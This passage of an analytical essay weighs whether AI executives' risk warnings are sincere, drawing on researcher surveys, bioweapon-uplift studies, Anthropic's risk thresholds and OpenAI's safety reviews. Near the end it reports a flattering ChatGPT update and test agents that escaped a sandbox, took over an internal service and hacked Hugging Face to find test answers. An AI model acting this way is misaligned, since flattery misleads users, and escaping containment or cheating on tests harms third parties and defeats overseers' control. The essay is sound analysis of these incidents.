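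Other critics think the warnings are meant to distract people. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Jacobin makes the same complaint. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of such warnings on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. The warnings could still take up legislators' limited time, leaving less for those harms.

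In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), Atal Ahmadzai argues that AI companies have a legal motive for talking about AI "going rogue", because treating their software as an independent agent shields them from accountability. He compares this treatment to the legal personhood that the English crown gave the East India Company. He attributes the Hugging Face attack to human failures such as flawed procedures and reckless competition, and says AI laboratories preferred to describe how autonomous the model had been.

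The language that Ahmadzai criticises is common. Amodei, for example, writes that OpenAI's agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". But blaming the model would be a poor defence in court, because judges usually ask whether the company took reasonable care. A company that has publicly predicted an accident can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Amodei also asked for outsiders to work inside his company and report incidents, which would give anyone suing it more evidence.

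### Regulatory capture

According to Alexander, the most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. In Stoller's version, executives have "engineered a slow-motion panic" to keep control of how AI is governed. Coxon would have been an unlikely choice for such a campaign, since he accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives, but companies can also exploit a panic they didn't start.

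Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, had made a similar charge years earlier. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, he accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including those that publish their models for anyone to use. He also argued that entrepreneurs can use alarm to attract investors and attention, politicians can use it to pose as saviours, and people who sell help with compliance can gain customers when regulations increase.

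Amodei has tried to answer part of this charge. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks for lighter rules for small companies that aren't working at the frontier. That makes him less likely to want to shut out start-ups, but he could still want rules that hurt Anthropic's direct rivals. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks Amodei's plan would hurt those rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

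Suppose this testing costs $50 million a year. Anthropic already pays for it, so a law requiring it wouldn't raise Anthropic's costs but would add $50 million a year to those of each rival that doesn't test. This gives Anthropic a commercial motive to ask for the law. But a company that sincerely thought testing was essential would also start testing before asking for a law. Karpf's observation is about equally likely whether or not Amodei is sincere, so it is weak evidence either way.

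Anthropic's support for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would be more informative about its motives. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. A limit on only the most capable models would bind the leading company first and let others catch up, whereas a limit on how fast every company could improve would preserve the leader's advantage. If Anthropic is currently winning, as Karpf thinks, its choice between these two designs would be a useful test. Amodei's September essay promises that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would suit the leading company.

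### What AI executives said before they had companies

Alexander thinks all these theories are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that AI executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about the past is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a discussion about AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The transcript is 62 pages long. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Amodei writes in his November essay that he entered AI in 2014, came to see the risks soon afterwards, and was working on them by 2016. The transcript shows that he was interested in the risks earlier than he claims, so he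 can't have invented that interest later to make himself look good.

The records from 2017 are more useful because they concern coordination between companies, which Amodei proposed in 2026. In 2017 he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI. That July he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He also hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, reported that Hedley gave executives a presentation suggesting that AI laboratories could avoid a "catastrophic" race by forming a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

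Hedley remembers that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. That is one participant's memory of a conversation nine years earlier, so it is weaker evidence than the presentation. But the presentation alone makes it unlikely that Amodei first thought of coordination in 2026 to protect Anthropic's lead, because he had already wanted it when he had no company to protect.

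Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yet by 2017, according to the New Yorker, he was telling intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project that they could find no evidence of. He could have sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and still made claims about the danger because they were useful to him.

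Early sincerity is also weaker evidence about newer claims. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He changed his mind when his company was ahead and about to sell shares. He attributed the change to two recent developments, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. Their timing makes his explanation plausible, but an honest man with a financial interest might also have found these reasons more convincing than he otherwise would.

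Ng describes how such a shift can happen without anyone lying. He has seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, gradually become more alarmist, and then remain so because they want to be consistent. He has no measurements to support this. He admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he tries to argue about policies instead.

### What people gave up

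According to Alexander, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic's public offering. Karpf is less impressed, and predicts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that Coxon will find another well-paid job in AI safety almost immediately. A new salary might not replace lost shares, but people who leave such companies usually keep any shares they have already earned, so the size of Coxon's sacrifice depends on how many he forfeited. Like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, his resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe.

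Employees who stay may believe what Hubinger says they believe. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, because rivals copy its practices to attract staff and customers. Someone who accepts this could think AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and still work at Anthropic. The argument also lets employees keep their shares without feeling guilty, so some of them have probably accepted it too easily.

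Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei, who he thinks has a conscience and believes what he says. Karpf asks, in effect, why Amodei didn't delay Anthropic's public offering if the danger is so urgent. Amodei could reply that a richer Anthropic has more influence over the industry. Altman was at least willing to call an OpenAI offering ill-advised, although companies have many reasons to postpone one.

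Alexander's argument that the plots would be dumb is the weakest of the three. The warnings did bring the companies trouble, including the president's hostility and a lawsuit, and some people took them as a reason to stop building data centres. But clever people often follow bad strategies, and this one wasn't obviously bad. Anthropic's offering broke records ten weeks after Amodei's essay, though nobody knows whether investors would have paid more or less for the shares without the essay.

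### What other researchers worry about

Alexander's first argument rests largely on surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation that has asked AI researchers about the future since 2016. Critics of those surveys prefer one that a University College London (UCL) team ran in summer 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as given by DailyAI, seem very different.

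| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals | 4,260 authors of AI papers in an open online archive, of whom 3,718 answered this question |
| Question | How likely is AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
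| Form of answer | A probability | Their own words |
| Result | Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question | 3.4% named existential risk |

The two results are compatible. A researcher might put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 percent but worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. The UCL team also counted some closely related worries separately. Another 4.0 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want. Adding answers about advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12 percent. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent), roughly the harms OpenAI had feared from GPT-2.

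Still, people who had thought hard about a 10 percent chance of everyone dying would probably name it first. The UCL result suggests that respondents to the AI Impacts survey came up with many of their probabilities only when asked. O'Donovan and colleagues make the related criticism that the question treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar objections.

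AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that people have underestimated how robust and credible its survey is because they misunderstand its methods. The organisation asked about extinction in four ways and says the answers were consistent, but the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10 percent chance varied by nearly 14 percentage points between versions of the question.

The UCL survey has weaknesses of its own. Only about 5 percent of the people invited completed it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI's social effects. The team also began with the view that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

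The difference between academics' and industry researchers' answers is better evidence of the companies' motives than the overall level of worry. If working for an AI company made people exaggerate the danger, researchers in industry should have named existential risk more often than academics. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same proportion of each group named it. Researchers in firms were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7 percent of them named hype as their main worry, against 4 percent of the others. If working in industry affected their views, it seems to have made them less worried.

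The similarity between the two groups is not conclusive. About 126 people named existential risk. If industry and government supplied 23 percent of those answers, as they did of the whole sample, only about 30 of them came from people outside universities and research organisations. With so few, the true proportion of people in industry and government who would name existential risk could easily be between 2 and 5 percent. Few of those 30 can have been executives at frontier developers, who have the most to gain.

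So Alexander is right that researchers with no company money at stake also take extinction seriously, at least when asked. But he overstates Geoffrey Hinton's independence. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade before he left in 2023 to warn about AI, so he is better evidence about people who leave companies than about people who never worked for one. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, spent his career mainly in universities and says he regrets his life's work.

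Both surveys also came before the rapid progress that frightened Amodei. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. So by November 2026, Amodei's proposal was not unusual in his profession.

### Sincere but mistaken

Karpf agrees with Alexander that most of the people raising the alarm are sincere, but he thinks they have talked one another into extreme and mistaken conclusions. He says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community that tries to improve its members' reasoning, and that their careers, fortunes and romances are all tied to it. Karpf calls them ideologues and compares Rationalism's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood. The publicity from their warnings still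 helps to sell AI, but on this account it is a by-product.

This theory explains why agreement among Anthropic's employees is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei writes that many people joined the company because it was known for responsible practices. Recruiting this way fills a company with people who were already worried, just as a company that attracts optimists fills with optimists, so in either case the employees' shared opinion isn't thousands of independent judgments.

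But Karpf's theory can't show that the opinion is false, because people can pick up a true belief from their friends. To show that, Karpf would need evidence about what the systems can do. The theory also fits Hinton and Bengio badly, since they made their names in mainstream AI research and raised the alarm only late in their careers.

Some of that evidence may come soon. Amodei's fear about the botnet covers March to September 2027. He said only that a swarm might be capable of taking over the internet by then, so the absence of a takeover wouldn't refute him. But researchers could test whether the best models can hijack large numbers of machines on a closed network. The 10 percent estimate of extinction within a decade has no comparable test.

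Karpf also predicts that AI executives will abandon their promises as soon as keeping them becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has kept the first one so far. By November, according to Amodei, it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. Karpf doubts that this arrangement will restrain anyone, because Anthropic could send its evaluators home, whereas the law requires banks to accept supervisors in their offices. If the evaluators earn far less than Anthropic's engineers, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, and the money comes from people invested in Anthropic, they may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

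He overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called for governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, and the November essay proposed legislation. But his objection to voluntary promises is sound. Anthropic's promise has not yet been tested in the way he describes, by an evaluator who wants to delay a profitable model.

### The interests of people who dismiss the danger

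The motives of those who say there is nothing to fear are equally open to suspicion. Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, so a slowdown would probably cost it a lot of money. Ng invests in AI start-ups and says he strongly favours open-source AI, which strict safety rules could restrict. Ng and Nvidia's executives may still be sincere, since they work among people who build things with AI and have seen it do a lot of good.

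In August, Huang said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). By the middle of September, when a slowdown had become a serious proposal, he was telling them to move fast. The two positions are compatible if he thought that no laboratory had lost control. But the timing of this change looks at least as convenient as Amodei's, and Amodei could point to new events that had changed his mind.

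CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports Huang's complaint that the predictions aren't based on science. His own estimate of a zero percent chance of extinction by 2030 has the same problem, because by the rules of probability, new evidence can change an estimate of 1 percent but not one of exactly zero. If Huang only meant that extinction by 2030 was very unlikely, many of the people he was criticising would agree with him.

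## Estimates of how much AI helps novices make biological weapons

Researchers can partly test whether AI will help untrained people make biological weapons, though they cannot run experiments on human extinction. They try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Even people who tried hard to estimate uplift accurately have both overestimated and underestimated it.

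### Two early studies

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment in which people made plans or looked for information but did no laboratory work. RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Experts scored the plans, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, meaning it could be due to chance. The experts thought none of the plans was likely to succeed.

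For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave GPT-4 to half of each group. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by an average of 0.88 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The biologists used a version that answered dangerous questions, so the students may have gained less partly because their version refused to help.

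Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organisations had overstated their results. RAND had announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", although it had studied only planning. In its abstract, RAND concluded more carefully that existing models did not measurably change the risk. Critics also objected to a statistical correction OpenAI had used, because the gain in accuracy would have been significant without it. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. A study that small can't support the words "at most", because it could easily miss a moderate effect.

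OpenAI sold the model it was testing, so it had a reason to welcome a low estimate. But RAND didn't sell models and got some of its funding from a foundation worried about catastrophic risks, yet it announced its result more boldly than OpenAI did. Both organisations probably made the common mistake of treating a failure to find an effect as evidence that there was none.

RAND also noticed some teams struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so it added a team that knew language models well. That team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND concluded that the people on a team mattered more than whether they had a chatbot.

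### The test that models passed early

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about solving practical problems in virology. Virologists wrote and reviewed them, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The test covers knowledge relevant to risk, but as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, it doesn't measure whether anyone could misuse biology from start to finish.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

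The people who made this underestimate mostly had no AI products to sell. Many of the experts worked on biosecurity, so any bias from their jobs should have made them expect dangerous capabilities sooner than they arrived. Instead, they seem to have made the same mistake as the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

The experts' median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 was 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI could match the top virologists. The experts treated that condition as hypothetical, but AI met it soon afterwards.

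### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do physical laboratory work, which a high score on a written test doesn't show. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

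| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The groups didn't differ significantly on the trial's main outcome, which was how many people completed all three core tasks. On the easiest task, the difference narrowly missed significance among all participants but was significant among regular attenders. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for comparing the groups on several tasks, so one significant result could be due to chance. But other results also suggested that AI helped. People with AI completed the easiest task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

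After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the models may have slightly reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect a smaller effect than the one it was designed to find. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The chance would have been 73 percent if they had tripled the odds.

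Suppose an observer had thought it equally likely that the models had no effect and that they doubled the odds. The chance of a non-significant result was about 95 percent if the models had no effect and 64 percent if they doubled the odds, so the observer should still think there is a 40 percent chance that they doubled the odds. The AI group did slightly worse, which should lower this estimate further but doesn't rule out a doubling.

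The trial also left out some obstacles and sources of help. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, all of which would make real misuse harder. But the AI group could use the models only during sessions, and 40 percent of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the most harm the best models could do, and those models are now more than a year old.

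Funding for the trial came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Neither controlled the design, and the researchers registered their main question in advance, which made it hard for anyone to pick a convenient result afterwards.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts with what happened:

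| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. The virologists were furthest from the true success rates, mainly because they greatly overestimated how easy beginners would find laboratory work. Their forecasts implied that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated by combining tasks. With only 17 virologists, the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that they misjudged the novices more than they misjudged the models.

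The participants had similar misconceptions. Over the eight weeks, those with only the internet became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent.

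The second survey's median started at 0.3 percent, which is odd because AI had by then matched the top virologists on a test, and experts in the earlier survey had said this would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The comparison is rough, since the two surveys asked different people about slightly different disasters. But the second group also said they would put the risk at only 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. The first group therefore reacted more strongly to a hypothetical test score than the second did to hypothetical laboratory success, which is much closer to the actual danger. The first group may have overrated what the test would mean because no model had passed it yet.

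### How a high score and a null result can both be right

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-only tasks, using models from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. However, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The study involved only 57 novices, and only ten of them answered most of the written questions, but the effect was too large to put down to chance.

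Beginners can get only some of a model's knowledge out of it, and can apply only some of that in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the laboratory work by hand.

Suppose success requires both the right knowledge and practical skill, and that these are independent. (The numbers are illustrative.) AI raises a novice's chance of having the right knowledge from 50 percent to 90 percent, but the chance of having the practical skill is 10 percent either way:

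without AI: 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%
with AI: 0.90 × 0.10 = 9%

In groups the size of Hong's, that would mean about four successes without AI and seven with it. The trial would probably not have found this difference statistically significant, even though the model would have scored very well on a knowledge test.

A model's score therefore doesn't show that a novice using it can do what an expert can. The trial also leaves open whether AI helps dangerous people, because studies of novices can miss the danger from people with scientific training. If someone with training has an 80 percent chance of having the practical skill, the same improvement in knowledge raises the chance of success from 40 percent to 72 percent. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although the biologists also had the less restricted version. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm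 on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed real cases of misuse by scientific researchers.

### What Anthropic decided

Developers had to choose safeguards before anyone knew how much AI helps novices. Anthropic's safety framework requires stronger protections when a model reaches a certain capability level, or when the company can't show that the model is far enough below it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, including classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous help. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its own trials had found notable uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues, but such trials typically had only eight to ten participants.

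Hong and colleagues tested Opus 4 and other models that summer, and their results suggest that Opus 4 didn't transform what novices could do in a laboratory. Anthropic's decision could still have been sensible, because the company hadn't claimed that the model did this, and a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely threat. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey also thought safeguards would help a lot. They put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at only 0.4 percent if developers also protected their models from misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

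Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgment the company held "with some uncertainty".

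Anthropic had changed the higher threshold the month before, in its *Risk Report* (2026). The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may already significantly help people trying to make such weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help.

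In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. It had asked teams of experts to work on two demanding scenarios with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with an estimated 8.4 days to reproduce work that teams had done with Claude Opus 5.5. In 27 of 32 cases, participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overstated how original its ideas were.

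Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold but doubted the method, because each new model scores a little higher than the last and Anthropic decides whether the increase is enough without first saying what score would be. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had already pointed out that Anthropic's judgment depends heavily on tests with human participants. Such tests are slow and use few people, so they share some of the weaknesses of the early uplift studies.

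### Which explanation fits

If the errors come mainly from measurement, people who rely on written tests should overestimate uplift and people who rely on small experiments should underestimate it, whether or not they have a stake in the answer. This fits the researchers and forecasters well. RAND and OpenAI gave too much weight to null results, and forecasters who knew how well models did on tests expected too much uplift in the laboratory. Measurement problems don't explain why experts thought the models would take until after 2030 to match the virologists, which was an ordinary failure to foresee how fast AI would improve.

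If fear were distorting the forecasts, they should be too high and stay high despite reassuring evidence. The forecasters did overestimate how much AI would help novices, but after seeing the trial's results, far more of them lowered their estimate of the danger than raised it. Fear also can't explain why biosecurity experts were so slow to expect a capability that worried them, though it may have contributed to the jump from 0.3 to 1.5 percent in the first survey.

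A company that was being deliberately cautious would adopt stricter safeguards than its best estimate of the danger required, and would admit that the estimate was lower or uncertain. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 seems to fit this description, but its decisions in 2026 fit less well. In 2025 it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold and acted as though it had, but in September 2026 it was unsure about the higher threshold and acted as though the model had not crossed it. Anthropic may have had better evidence the second time, and the low feasibility scores in November suggest that later models still fell short of the higher threshold. But it also narrowed that threshold as its models approached it, which a company trying to err on the side of caution would not normally do.

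The commercial explanation predicts that a developer that wants to appear both powerful and careful will overstate what its model can do and understate the danger that remains with safeguards on. Anthropic's verdicts, above CB-1 and below CB-2, would suit such a developer, and so would its marketing. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had made generally available, and as "made safe for general use". But a model that really was moderately dangerous would get the same verdict and much the same marketing.

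The safeguards also made Anthropic's product less useful, because they switched customers to a weaker model when they detected a risky subject, sometimes over harmless questions about health. The company changed them after two months, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent. A company interested only in looking careful would have had little reason to accept so many false alarms, though it could have underestimated how much they would annoy people. The quick correction is consistent with both sincere concern about safety and self-interest, because unnecessary switches protect nobody and drive customers away.

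Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to publish, before it tests a model, the result that would put the model over CB-2. Doing so could make Anthropic's motives easier to judge. An honest company would lose little, because it would give up only the freedom to interpret the results in a convenient way after seeing them.

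## AI companies' safety assessments of their own models

A threshold for biological weapons is one part of how a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer runs most of the tests, interprets the results, writes the report and makes the decision while customers are waiting for the model. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures of its own process, so outsiders can follow what its staff knew and when.

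### How a developer approves a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company made before changing the model behind ChatGPT:

- automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks";
- safety tests, mostly of whether the model helps malicious users, but also of how it answers questions about subjects such as suicide;
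- for the most capable models, tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave;
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company studies their reactions.

Only some of these checks could stop a release. OpenAI would hold back a model that failed its main safety tests, but it used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. For major launches, it publishes its safety testing in a document called a system card. Before release, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and makes recommendations, but the company makes the final decision. OpenAI affirmed this review practice in 2024, and Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cited it in a letter to Sam Altman.

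### The flattery update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the old version.

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its practice answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like those that scored well. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new score probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked useful individually, together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

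| Check | What OpenAI learned from it before release |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions | Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | Nothing, because OpenAI didn't have one |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just used to train the model, so a flattering model was likely to do well on it. The expert testers were the only check that could catch a problem nobody had written a test for. They complained mainly about tone and style and didn't call the problem flattery, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI hadn't yet made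 their work part of the release process.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good test results because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call". Like the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, the testers had incomplete evidence, and the people in charge expected them to prove that something was wrong. The evidence in April didn't show that the update was harmful, but it didn't justify much confidence that it was safe either, because no test covered a danger the company already knew about.

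OpenAI had a commercial reason to trust the A/B test, since people keep using a chatbot they like. But software companies routinely trust such tests, so OpenAI might well have made the same decision without that motive. The account comes from OpenAI itself, and a company would rather admit that it overlooked a problem than that it ignored a warning. OpenAI admitted both, which makes its account more credible.

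Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company's 2025 account of a ChatGPT update shows that staff had discussed flattery, but not that anyone expected the update to hurt people. Internal messages from before the release would be much better evidence of what the company knew.

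### The test models that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never planned to release, could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with attacks. It relied instead on a sandbox, a computing environment that was meant to keep the models off the internet. AI agents running on the two models escaped the sandbox, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

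In its 21 July statement disclosing the breach, OpenAI (2026) still described its test environment as "highly isolated". In a technical report that August, OpenAI said it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. That reasoning was partly circular, because OpenAI ran the test to find out how well the research model could hack, in a sandbox that was secure only if the model couldn't hack its way out.

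Staff had also seen several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others through a shared service, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
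| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Shut the service down, repaired the known faults and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | Connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

Some people at OpenAI had therefore had evidence since late May that the sandbox leaked, so the belief that it was highly isolated was mistaken by the standard used here. But the evidence hadn't reached everyone who needed it. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand that the agents were communicating with one another.

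In June, the on-call staff may have let the test continue because an alarm about hacking looks normal during a hacking test. In July, their colleagues found a much more serious intrusion, repaired what they found and restarted the tests within two days. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan found at NASA.

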